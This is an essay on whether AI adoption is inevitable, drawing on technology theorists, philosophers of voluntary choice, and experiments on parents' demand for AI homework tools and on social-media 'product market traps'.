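The American political theorist Langdon Winner is harder to classify. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. A hospital might buy the ranking system to improve emergency care and find that the software reports waiting times very precisely. Its staff might then gradually come to mean "short waits" when they talk about good care, without anyone having decided to change the goal.

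Readers disagree about whether this makes Winner a determinist. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe grouped Winner with the scholars who credited technology with a will of its own. Van de Poel reads Winner as thinking that technology only appears autonomous because people have misconceptions about it.

Winner's later writing fits van de Poel's reading better. In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), he wrote that historians and sociologists of technology now find ideas of inevitability "laughable". His example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago.

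But Winner did not fully agree with those historians either. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes an essay he published a few years later, in which he calls their methods useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for illuminating present ones. The two complaints are compatible, because people may have had a choice about every technology they now live with and still have drifted into most of them.

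### Design as a choice

The historians Winner had in mind belong to a school called the social construction of technology. Its best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, young men valued the high-wheeled model as a daring sporting machine, while many women and older riders thought it was dangerous. The groups wanted designers to solve different problems, and the low, chain-driven bicycle became standard only after years of competition between designs. On this account, a technology can develop along more than one path, and the path it takes depends on whose view of it prevails.

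Van de Poel points out that the model does not treat what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor. In 1880, for example, negotiation between riders would not have produced a lightweight electric bicycle.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg extended the same line of thought to politics, arguing that if designs reflect the interests of whoever had influence over them, the people who live with a technology should have influence too. One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. American boilers exploded for decades, and owners treated the deaths as an accepted part of steam travel, until Congress imposed safety standards in 1852. After that, engineers took meeting the standards to be part of what made something a boiler. With similar influence, nurses and patients might get a ranking system that gives severe pain more weight or shows the reasons for its rankings.

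Influence over a technology's design is a real form of control, but it differs from control over deployment. Steamboat passengers got better boilers without getting to decide whether there should be steamboats, though most of them probably didn't want to decide that. Similarly, someone who objects to any machine ranking of patients gains little from a place on the design panel.

### Technological momentum

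Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity systems, held that determinists and constructionists are each right about a different stage. When a system is young, people can shape it to their purposes. As it grows, it acquires specialised equipment, as well as investors, trained staff and customers who have reasons to keep it going, and by then it shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes called this technological momentum. Van de Poel stresses that the resistance to change is at least partly social, since it comes from organisations, money and institutions as well as machinery. This resistance also underlies the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can most easily change a technology before they know what it will do.

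In the interview, Dafoe retells Hughes's account of British electricity. Britain at first had many small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local government. The extra cost of this arrangement eventually became excessive, which Dafoe connects with war, and Britain moved to a national grid.

The case can support either side. Local preference held off the efficient design for a long time, but the efficient design eventually won. Dafoe suspects this is typical. He thinks people often overstate how far early choices lock a society into one path, because the winning technology would usually have won anyway on costs and benefits. If he is right, momentum explains why large systems are hard to remove but not why those particular systems grew large.

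### The argument that adoption is inevitable

The most serious argument for inevitability doesn't need technology to have a will or a logic of its own. It needs only competition, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The technology gives an advantage to those who adopt it.
2. Those who decline it lose to those who adopt it.
3. Nobody can stop everyone from adopting it.
4. So adoption will happen, whatever anyone prefers.

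Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend the conclusion with little hedging. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Much of their evidence is about simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids.

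This is good evidence that inventions appear once their prerequisites exist. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because Gray and Bell could both have invented the telephone without anyone having to install one. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago is unconvinced, since people could have pushed handcarts. Either way, a society knew of a very useful device and did not put it to practical use.

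Dafoe offers a mechanism for adoption, which the evidence on invention leaves out. When a historian argued that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it, Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Many groups can ignore a new technology when it appears, but if one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Rivals seldom have to carry out this threat, because governments and firms anticipate losing and adopt in advance, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid learning from crashes.

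*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, provides some statistical support. It examines how countries took up twenty technologies over two centuries and finds that adoption was faster when competition between states was stronger. Milner and Solstad's explanation is that leaders who feared attack or coercion were willing to enact policies that sped up adoption. So the pressure works through government decisions. The finding is about speed and doesn't show that every country eventually had to adopt every technology.

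Dafoe limits the claim by scale and by the strength of competition. Scholars who study daily life and single inventions tend to find choice everywhere, while those who study centuries and civilisations tend to find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe compares them to scientists of water, who can explain ripples by the wind and tides by the moon without contradiction. A pattern that holds over centuries therefore does not determine what a hospital must buy next year. On competition, Dafoe accepts that military rivalry has declined a great deal, though he thinks an appeal to national security can still push a country into reform.

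### How large the advantage is

Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can resist some technologies. They say the United States nearly gave up nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job at a similar price. In their view, societies can easily restrict a technology when they have a good substitute, but not when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.

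Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any adoption can be explained by a decisive advantage and any refusal by the lack of one. That is a fair complaint about how people often use the theory, but the theory could be tested by estimating the advantage from trials and costs before looking at whether people adopted the technology. Few of the historical examples on either side meet that standard.

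The point about substitutes also weakens the case for inevitability in the places where people most want a choice. In an emergency department, triage nurses can already substitute for the ranking system. Barnett and colleagues' reasoning implies that a hospital or a government could easily do without the software if nurses do the job about as well for about as much money, but not if the software is much better or much cheaper. The answer therefore depends on the particular use, which is why *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) considers business, education, medicine and defence separately. The essay's doubts about whether AI helps firms at all are dated, because the systems have improved a great deal since. It also asks what universities gain that would justify giving up the student essay, and that question has held up better.

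People can also change the size of the advantage. Drago points to renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it through years of losses. Dafoe is more doubtful about this kind of steering in general, because it requires someone to spot two workable paths early and predict correctly where each will lead.

### Japan's guns

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century, is a striking test of whether societies that decline a technology must lose to those that adopt it. Japan already had firearms when the shoguns took power. In Dafoe's account, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. Some historians think this overstates the case, because farmers kept many guns to drive animals off their crops. The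 shoguns may therefore have restricted the use of guns in war more than guns themselves.

The policy lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a real choice, but only for as long as the Western powers allowed it. The sea also helped protect Japan. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner.

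Japan's experience with guns resembles that of a country that holds back on AI while its rivals do not, especially in weapons and export industries. Even there, the comparison is limited because one government controlled nearly all of Japan's gunmakers, whereas anyone can now download a capable AI model. AI has also been changing far too quickly for a country to expect two centuries before it faces the consequences of holding back.

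The comparison with Japan is much weaker for a school or a public hospital. A school district that turns down an AI tutor faces no military threat. A state school that declines one may look old-fashioned and lose a few pupils to its neighbours, but its funding and buildings do not pass to the school that accepted. Private hospitals that compete for patients and insurance contracts are closer to Japan's position. Japan's decision eventually ended, but it held for two hundred years, and few school boards would need theirs to last longer.

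### Weapons, clones and copies

Whether anyone can stop everyone from developing a technology is partly a historical question. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back, because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were. The examples include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a planned Soviet internet. Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases but warns that many need further analysis.

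Societies do choose their technologies, but the electric car may not be an example. It had a large share of the American car market around 1900, and *Paths Untaken* attributes its decline to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Poor batteries would explain the decline at least as well, in which case the electric car lost to a competitor without society having rejected it.

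Nuclear weapons are a better case because their military advantage is not in doubt. Barnett and colleagues treat them as the true test, and note that many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. But by Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some states still have the bomb, but its overwhelming military advantage did not lead every state that could seek it to build it.

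Governments see the most advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, as a source of power over rivals, and building either takes expensive, conspicuous facilities. But only governments own nuclear weapons, which have no everyday use, whereas the same AI model can mark essays and draft clinic letters. Maas's *Paths Untaken* lists some conditions that helped restrain technologies in the past: long and uncertain development before any benefit, no profitable uses in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas judges all of them absent or weaker for AI.

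Societies have held back from human cloning even though it poses no such manufacturing difficulty. Scientists have had the basic means for about a generation, and a single clinic could in principle offer it, yet no country has made cloned children part of ordinary life. Barnett and colleagues concede that this looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge, so one generation of restraint proves little. That distinction seems right for AI in general, which can pay off within weeks. But some uses of AI in schools are closer to cloning. If an AI tutor's main effect is on how well children reason as adults, nobody will know who gained from it for fifteen years, and a district that waits gives up less than advertisers suggest.

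Societies have also failed to control technologies. Barnett and colleagues recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and tried to restrict it, but the effort collapsed within five years as copies spread over the internet. AI models are also software, and a government that tried to keep people from obtaining them might do no better. It may have more success controlling how institutions use AI, because that use is harder to hide. People could use encryption alone and in private, whereas a hospital that uses AI to rank its patients is licensed and inspected, and several hundred people witness its work each day.

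The claim that nobody can stop everyone is plausible when it is about inventing AI, but much less plausible when it is about a particular use of AI. To keep AI rankings out of a country's emergency departments, a government has to bind the competing hospitals there, which it already regulates, and does not have to stop anyone abroad. Barnett and colleagues say that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but not to forgo it entirely. Control over deployment mostly requires the delay or regulation that they accept may be possible.

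Their conclusion also shifts from the claim that AI will eventually be used somewhere to the claim that it will soon be used here, for this purpose, which does not follow. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made a similar complaint about the most dangerous systems, arguing that trying to avoid building them was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

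Several critics argue that claims that a technology is inevitable help bring about its adoption. Winner called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1998, and worried that people who should be deciding how to use technology in schools and clinics would not resist what they thought was inevitable. Eisikovits adds that AI companies have an obvious interest in this belief because they make money from adoption. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Acting Upon Us* that determinism is useful to the few who hold power over technology because it makes their choices look like necessities.

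To see how the prophecy could work, suppose ten hospitals would each rather do without the ranking system, but each would buy it to avoid being one of the last two or three without one. They all buy if they all expect the others to, and none buys if they all expect the others to hold off. A prediction of universal adoption or of none could therefore come true with the same hospitals, software and preferences. Predictions matter less where a system is so good that each hospital would buy it whatever the others did.

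Institutions can also mandate adoption. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* cites Ohio State University, which requires the use of AI under an "AI fluency" scheme, and Purdue University, which requires competence in AI for graduation. The newsletter argues that it is odd for people so sure AI is inevitable to work so hard to impose it. Drago makes the same point about Mechanize, whose essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

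This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it is consistent to hasten something that would have come anyway. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, so they regard the timing as open. The timing may be all that matters for a child who is in school for only a dozen years or so.

More generally, a prediction can serve someone's interests and still be true, as when a heating company correctly forecasts a cold winter. People who are not enthusiasts also hold the determinist view. *Water above the ocean* accepts a form of determinism and treats it as a reason to fear AI, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may not treat them well. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the researcher danah boyd observes that investors like deterministic claims in a sales pitch, but that critics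 of technology often think the same way. Dafoe formed his view as a graduate student, before he worked for Google DeepMind.

Unlike the heating company, which cannot make the winter colder by forecasting it, an AI supplier may help make its own forecast come true. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum said in an interview with the Carnegie Council that AI is not weather, because people build it and could build it differently or not at all. A supplier's interest is not evidence that its forecast is false, but it is a good reason to ask whether hospitals would still buy AI if they had never heard the forecast.

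Dafoe argues that people who want to change the course of events need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will spend their effort where it meets equal resistance. This is his reply to the charge that his kind of theory robs people of their agency. By his account of competition, a hospital that refuses a technology on its own will meet such resistance, because its rivals keep the advantage it gives up. A rule that also covers the rivals removes that advantage, at least within the country.

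## Free choice under pressure to adopt

A hospital may buy the ranking system only because its rivals have one. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice made under that pressure is free. If it is, it seems fair for the hospital to bear the costs.

### Three accounts of free choice

Joseph Raz tied freedom to autonomy, which he understood as being part author of one's own life. Penner writes in *Taking Raz Seriously* that this requires the capacity to run one's life, enough significant options, and some independence from other people.

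Raz illustrated the need for options with a man who falls into a pit and can't get out. He has enough food to survive, and he can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. He could make hundreds of such decisions a day without shaping his life. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that bad luck is enough to deprive the man of meaningful choice, even if nobody pushed him. A nurse who can change the ranking software's colours and alarm volume, but has no say in whether the department uses it, has much the same kind of options.

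Wall also argues that more options don't always make people more autonomous, because some tempt people away from what they meant to do. A teenager who wants to write her own essay may find that easier to do without a chatbot open in the next tab.

Raz's account concerns a person's life as a whole, so it is hard to apply to a single contract. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a test for particular choices in a reply, *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Under this test, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, not on the person's tastes.

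*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) discusses two of Serena Olsaretti's examples. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she stays non-voluntarily, because she would die crossing the desert around it. Wendy isn't free to leave hers, because it has a fence she can't cross, but she stays voluntarily, since she is happy there and would stay even if the fence came down. By the same reasoning, a hospital that would have bought the ranking system anyway buys it voluntarily, even if its insurer would have insisted.

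Colburn adds that people's beliefs about their options affect whether they choose voluntarily. A bank manager opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her, not knowing that the gun is unloaded. She could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Similarly, managers who wrongly believe that a hospital without AI will have to close may buy AI non-voluntarily. Claims that AI adoption is inevitable could therefore make it less voluntary without removing any options. Olsaretti agrees that beliefs matter but asks whether every kind of belief should count.

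Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. Someone who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond has no morally acceptable alternative to wading in, but Colburn thinks it would be odd to call the rescue non-voluntary. He therefore counts an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose well-being that person treats as their own, as a parent may with a child. The harm must be more than we could reasonably expect someone to bear. An option does not become unacceptable just because another is far better, so a hospital can't say it had no choice merely because the software was excellent. A doctor who adopts software only because it would be wrong to keep patients waiting acts voluntarily on Colburn's view, but perhaps not on Olsaretti's, since she thinks the moral character of options should count too.

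Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, thought that whether a choice is voluntary depends on how the person's options came to be limited. If nature limited them, or other people did so while acting within their rights, the choice is still voluntary. In one example, twenty-six men and twenty-six women want to marry and agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says their choice is voluntary because the other fifty people had the right to marry as they did. He takes a similar view of everyday trade in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, where he asks whether someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door needs to justify this to the owners.

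On this view, a hospital that buys under pressure from its competitors acts voluntarily. So does one that buys because its insurer insists, provided the insurer is entitled to set its own terms. Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, rejects Nozick's definitions of freedom and voluntariness as implausible because they depend on rights. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, also argues that rights alone aren't enough to define them. Nozick's definition of voluntariness makes it circular to defend a market on the ground that its exchanges are voluntary, because we would first have to know that everyone was entitled to act as they did, which is a large part of what the defence was meant to establish.

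Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, which criticizes Olsaretti, discusses a passage comparing a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who must take a job at any wage or suffer severe hardship. The review objects that, on this view, people can be forced without anybody forcing them. But a flood can force people out of their homes, so the idea is less strange than it sounds.

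Nozick's account is useful for deciding whether anyone has wronged the hospital, but less useful for deciding whether the hospital had control over the deployment, because a hospital can lose that control without anyone violating its rights. Olsaretti's test is more relevant to control, but she makes voluntariness a necessary condition for holding people responsible for their choices. A hospital that had no acceptable alternative could therefore disclaim responsibility for buying a bad system, and its patients might reasonably want to know who was responsible instead.

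### Where the pressure comes from

Adoption pressure is any disadvantage that people or organisations face for not using a technology that others use or that an authority wants used. It can come from rivals, peers or employers, and a shortage of money or staff can make it much harder to resist.

Rivals put pressure on a hospital by taking something it needs, such as patients or insurance contracts. By Olsaretti's test, whether the hospital adopts the ranking system freely depends largely on how much it would lose without it. A hospital that would otherwise close has no acceptable alternative to adopting it, but one that would lose 2% of its patients probably does, however much its managers dislike the loss.

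Peers can put pressure on people without taking anything from them. People may adopt a tool because they would feel left out or look old-fashioned without it, but peer pressure can also discourage adoption. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with sixteen people who worked in or closely studied journalism, law, medicine or public services. One interviewee said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another described a hospital where a secure language model had become available to all clinicians and some were trying it out. Schoolchildren's peers are often also their rivals, since friends compete for the same grades and university places.

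An employer's order differs from both because someone with authority has decided that others will use the technology. Yu and Talwalkar separate an organisation's decision to acquire an AI tool from a worker's voluntary decision to keep consulting it, and note that workers sometimes decline to use a tool despite pressure from the organisation. A hospital that requires its doctors to use a language model removes a choice they would have if it only offered the model. How free a worker is to disobey depends on the penalty and on whether she could find another job.

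Figures on the use of AI at work do not show how often employers impose it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of American adults who use generative AI, in which 48.6% used it for work. On average, respondents estimated that it supported about a fifth of their work. These figures count an analyst who asked for a subscription together with a clerk whose manager checks that she opens the program every morning. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask respondents whether they would stop if their employer let them. Without that question, high use at work is equally weak evidence that workers wanted the tools or that employers imposed them.

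A shortage of money or staff fits the definition of adoption pressure only loosely, because it can push a hospital towards AI even if no other hospital uses AI and no authority wants the hospital to. Suppose the emergency department is four nurses short and can't recruit, and patients will wait dangerously long without the software. Nobody has threatened the managers, but Brixel observes that we ordinarily think duress from circumstances compromises autonomy, as coercion by other people does.

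But a non-voluntary choice isn't always a bad one. If someone lowers a rope to the man in the pit, he takes it because he has no acceptable alternative, and it would make no sense to take the rope away to protect his autonomy. The short-staffed hospital may be just as glad to have the software. The danger is that someone so desperate will accept almost any terms. A department that needs the system by Monday has little power to negotiate a break clause or insist on a trial.

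These pressures also call for different remedies. A rule that binds every hospital can relieve pressure from rivals, but it would not help a hospital with too few nurses, and might leave it worse off. More money would help that hospital, but not a nurse whose manager has ordered her to use the software.

### A game with two parents

Pressure from rivals can lead people to adopt something that leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two parents each decide whether to let their child use AI for schoolwork. If only one child uses it, that child gains 3 points in relative school results and the other loses 3. Each child who uses AI also loses 2 points in later skill from getting less practice. If both children use it, neither gets ahead, but both lose the skill. The table shows the result for a parent's own child.

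| | Other child does not use AI | Other child uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Own child does not use AI** | 0 | −3 |
| **Own child uses AI** | +1 | −2 |

If the other child doesn't use AI, a parent gets +1 by allowing it and 0 by refusing. If the other child does use it, the parent gets −2 by allowing it and −3 by refusing. Each parent therefore does better by allowing AI, whatever the other does. So both allow it and end up with −2, when they could have had 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a rat race, in which each person gains by adopting something that many would prefer nobody had.

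More generally, let g be the relative gain from using AI and c the loss in later skill. Allowing AI improves a child's result by g − c whatever the other child does, so both parents allow it whenever g is greater than c. The relative gains then cancel, and each child loses c. If a warning raised the parents' estimate of c from 1 to 2, they would expect twice the loss but still allow AI. If they came to think c was 4, both would refuse.

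The trap depends on the gain being purely relative. If AI also taught each child something worth 3, both would end up with +1, and the parents would be right to welcome it. Real parents can also talk to each other, and two of them could probably reach an agreement. The parents of a whole year group would find this harder, and each would have a reason to break the agreement secretly.

By Nozick's test, both parents choose voluntarily, since each is entitled to help their own child. By Olsaretti's test, whether the choice is voluntary depends on what losing 3 means. If it means one poor report, refusing is acceptable and the choice is voluntary, but if it means the child loses their only chance of a university education, the choice may not be voluntary. So both parents can choose voluntarily and still bring about a result that neither wants. Showing that people chose AI freely therefore doesn't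 show that they are better off with it.

### The experiment with parents

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for a rat race of this kind among parents of children aged 13 to 18. A longer version with further experiments appeared in the journal PNAS as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (2026). The researchers recruited 1,992 participants for the two main experiments through Prolific, an online research platform. The headline results come from the first experiment, which had 993 participants, all in the United States. The second also included parents in Britain and Canada.

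The researchers asked each parent for the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a premium chatbot service worth $60 for that period, for their teenager's schoolwork. One participant in a hundred would win a prize, and a computer drew a random sum of money for each winner. Winners would get the subscription if their figure was higher than the sum, and the money if it was not.

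Under this procedure, parents do best by stating their true value. Suppose a parent values the subscription at $25 but says $40. If the computer draws $30, she gets the subscription instead of $30 in cash. If she says $10 and the computer draws $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription worth $25 to her. Parents had to correctly answer a question about how the procedure worked to continue, and only 49.9% did.

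Each parent said how much they would pay for the subscription in four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every extra 10 percentage points of use. Their average offer rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 at 20% use to $28 at 80%. Parents therefore wanted the subscription more when more teenagers used AI. Even the higher figure is less than half the subscription's price, so the result doesn't show that an average parent would buy it at full price.

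In the two-parent game, AI is worth the same to a parent whether or not the other child uses it, because g − c doesn't change, so the rise in the experiment needs a further explanation. The working paper's formal model assumes that wider use harms non-users more than users. This could happen if, for instance, teachers set harder homework once most of the class had AI help with it.

All the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. About half also read that high-school students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. On average, parents who read this warning came to think that AI harms thinking skills, while the others still thought it helps. The two groups' beliefs differed by 0.43 standard deviations.

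The warning had almost no effect on what they would pay. The average fell by 36 cents, with a margin of error from a fall of about $2.50 to a rise of about $1.80. This is a little surprising, even in a rat race, because a higher c in the two-parent game would lower the most parents would pay, though they would still buy at a low enough price. The working paper's model is consistent with no change because it includes a second effect in the opposite direction that could cancel the first.

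The second experiment, however, left out the sentence about AI's benefits, and there the same warning reduced willingness to pay by $4.22. The warning also weakened the effect of other teenagers' use, from about $2.09 to $1.41 for every 10 points. In a follow-up, a stronger warning reduced demand even though parents had also read about the benefits. But in every version, the amount parents would pay rose with other teenagers' use. The evidence suggests that information can reduce demand for AI without removing the influence of what other families do.

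The researchers also asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools. Of those who had not read the warning, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. Only parents who had read the warning favored a ban by a majority, so the PNAS paper goes too far when it describes the technology as one that parents "would collectively prefer to restrict". Still, 44% is a large share, given that 94.5% of the parents in that experiment said their teenagers already used AI.

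People can also want AI taught in schools while wishing it had never arrived. In a national survey reported in Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of parents of middle- and high-school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes, at least in a limited way. That question presupposes that AI is present, whereas Bursztyn and his colleagues asked parents to imagine its absence.

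### How far to trust the result

The participants had signed up to take surveys online, and nearly all of them used AI themselves. Half of the people who started failed the question about the prizes and dropped out. The parents who remained were probably more comfortable with technology and more attentive than most. This could bias the results in either direction. Enthusiasts might offer more for a chatbot, but they might also worry less about their children falling behind, since they can teach them to use one.

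The rates of use were largely hypothetical. The researchers told parents that the prize would depend on their answer for the situation closest to the true rate in their area. More than 70% of teenagers used AI in every region the survey covered except South Dakota, so the answer for 20% almost never affected the prize. The parents did not know this, and they rated each situation as reasonably likely.

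Someone who gives four figures in a row may also raise them simply because the question seems to call for it. In a version run to check this, 186 parents each saw only one rate. Those who saw 20% offered $17.98 on average, and those who saw 80% offered $26.02. The gap of about $8 is somewhat smaller than the original $11 but still substantial.

Parents might instead see wide use as a sign that the product is good, which would be ordinary learning rather than a rat race. The researchers reasoned that, if so, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI should rate the chatbot more highly and be less keen on a ban. They told some of 674 parents that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that about 80% did, and found neither effect to a significant degree. This counts against learning as the main explanation, though a parent could learn that AI raises grades without concluding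 that it is good for children.

Parents' own explanations give more modest support for the rat race. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their teenagers use AI when they would rather no student did. About 20% gave reasons that the researchers classed as social pressure, the most common category. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release about the research, attributes the fear of falling behind to about 20% of parents, but the figure covers only these 458. The social pressure category was also rather broad. It included a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common, which could equally be an ordinary wish to prepare a child for work. Other parents said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, or that they couldn't control what their children did. About 2% said the school required it.

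Support for a ban also depended on the kind of tool. In another experiment, 202 parents considered Khanmigo, which tutors students step by step, and Photomath, which solves problems for them. Parents' willingness to pay rose with other teenagers' use at a similar rate for both, but 56% supported banning maths solvers and only 39% supported banning tutors. So parents can feel pressure to buy a product without wanting it banned.

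### Product market traps

The idea behind the parents' experiment came from earlier work on social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) defined a product market trap as a product whose active users would prefer it not to exist. Economists usually measure a product's value by asking what people would pay for it, or accept to give it up, while everyone else carries on as before. This leaves out the possibility that other people's use has made it unpleasant to go without.

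*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users would pay $55 for four weeks of access, but $39 if fewer people on their campus used it. They would also pay an average of $24 for everyone on campus, themselves included, to lose access. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that average to $43.

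The same students valued having TikTok at $55 while others had it, and valued nobody having it at $24. These answers are consistent because a student may prefer an evening on TikTok to being the only person who hasn't seen the video everyone is discussing, but like an evening when nobody has TikTok best of all. When asked why they used something they wished would disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Some also mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

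A company can exploit such a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product, which increases demand without improving the product. For example, a homework platform might show parents a list of the pupils who had used its AI tutor that week. Parents who saw that their child's name was missing might buy the tutor even though their opinion of it hadn't improved.

The social media experiment is in one respect stronger evidence of a trap than the parents' experiment, because the students put a price on removing TikTok for everybody, whereas the parents only answered yes or no to a question about banning AI. A parent who mildly preferred a world without AI counted as much as one who would have paid hundreds of dollars for it. The parents were also deciding for their children, who might have answered differently.

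### What users would accept to give up AI

The best evidence that people gain from AI comes from measuring how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for one month for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate that users would need an average of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Across about 115 million adult users, this comes to roughly $172 billion a year, far more than the companies earn from consumers.

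The median was only about $11.40, so half of users would give up chatbots for a month for that amount or less. A minority who value them very highly pull up the mean, and 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so the true mean could be higher. The offer was hypothetical, though, and people may answer differently when it is real.

Even with honest answers, the method could not show whether users are in a trap, because the survey asked each person about giving up their own access while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose both children in the two-parent game already use AI. A parent whose child stopped alone would go from −2 to −3, and so would want a payment of 1. The two parents' answers add up to an apparent benefit of 2, even though each family is 2 worse off than if neither child used AI.

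Suppose instead that AI improves each child's result by 1 and has no effect on the other child. A parent would again want a payment of 1, and the total would again be 2, but this time it would be correct. The survey would produce the same figures in both cases, although AI harmed the families in one and helped them in the other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out good and bad effects on other people. These effects probably vary a lot with what people use AI for. In the survey, 83.5% used it to look for information and 54.6% for practical guidance. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get wax out of a carpet does not put anyone else at a disadvantage, and for uses like that the estimate may be about right. It could even be too low if one person's use helps others, as when a colleague's reports become easier to read. The estimate is most likely to overstate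 the benefit where people are ranked against each other, as applicants for the same job or university place are.

To find out, researchers could offer to pay chatbot users to give up AI for a month, on the condition that everyone else in their class or office did the same. If people asked for much less than they would to give it up alone, part of what they value in AI would be protection against other people's use of it. If they would pay to have everyone give it up, as the students would for TikTok, they would be in a trap, no matter how much they would demand to give it up alone.

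## How a technology becomes necessary

A technology is necessary when people can't give it up without losing something they need or are entitled to. Most necessary technologies were optional when they first appeared. Most people could still give up chatbots, which is why researchers can ask them what they would accept in exchange for doing so.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Sometimes a technology becomes necessary because it is the only remaining way to get a service. If a bank closes its last branch in a town and stops answering the telephone, its customers there need the app. A legal right to refuse the app would not help them, because they would have no alternative. They need the bank to reopen a counter, or to be barred from closing the last one in the first place.

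In other cases the old way still exists, but people who rely on it fall behind. A job applicant can still send a letter, but if employers read applications as they arrive, the job may be filled before the letter gets there. A rule that employers open nothing until a closing date would solve this by removing the advantage of speed, whereas better letterboxes would not. The applicant faces the same kind of pressure from rivals as the two parents did, but this pressure makes applying online necessary only when the loss is serious. By Olsaretti's test, someone who misses one job in fifty by applying by post still has an acceptable alternative to applying online, but someone who can't get any job that way does not.

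A norm or a law can also make a technology necessary for people who would manage well without it. A shopkeeper may keep accurate accounts in a paper ledger but still need digital records because the tax office accepts nothing else. The shopkeeper already has a working alternative and may not be losing customers, so the remedy would be to change the rule or grant an exemption.

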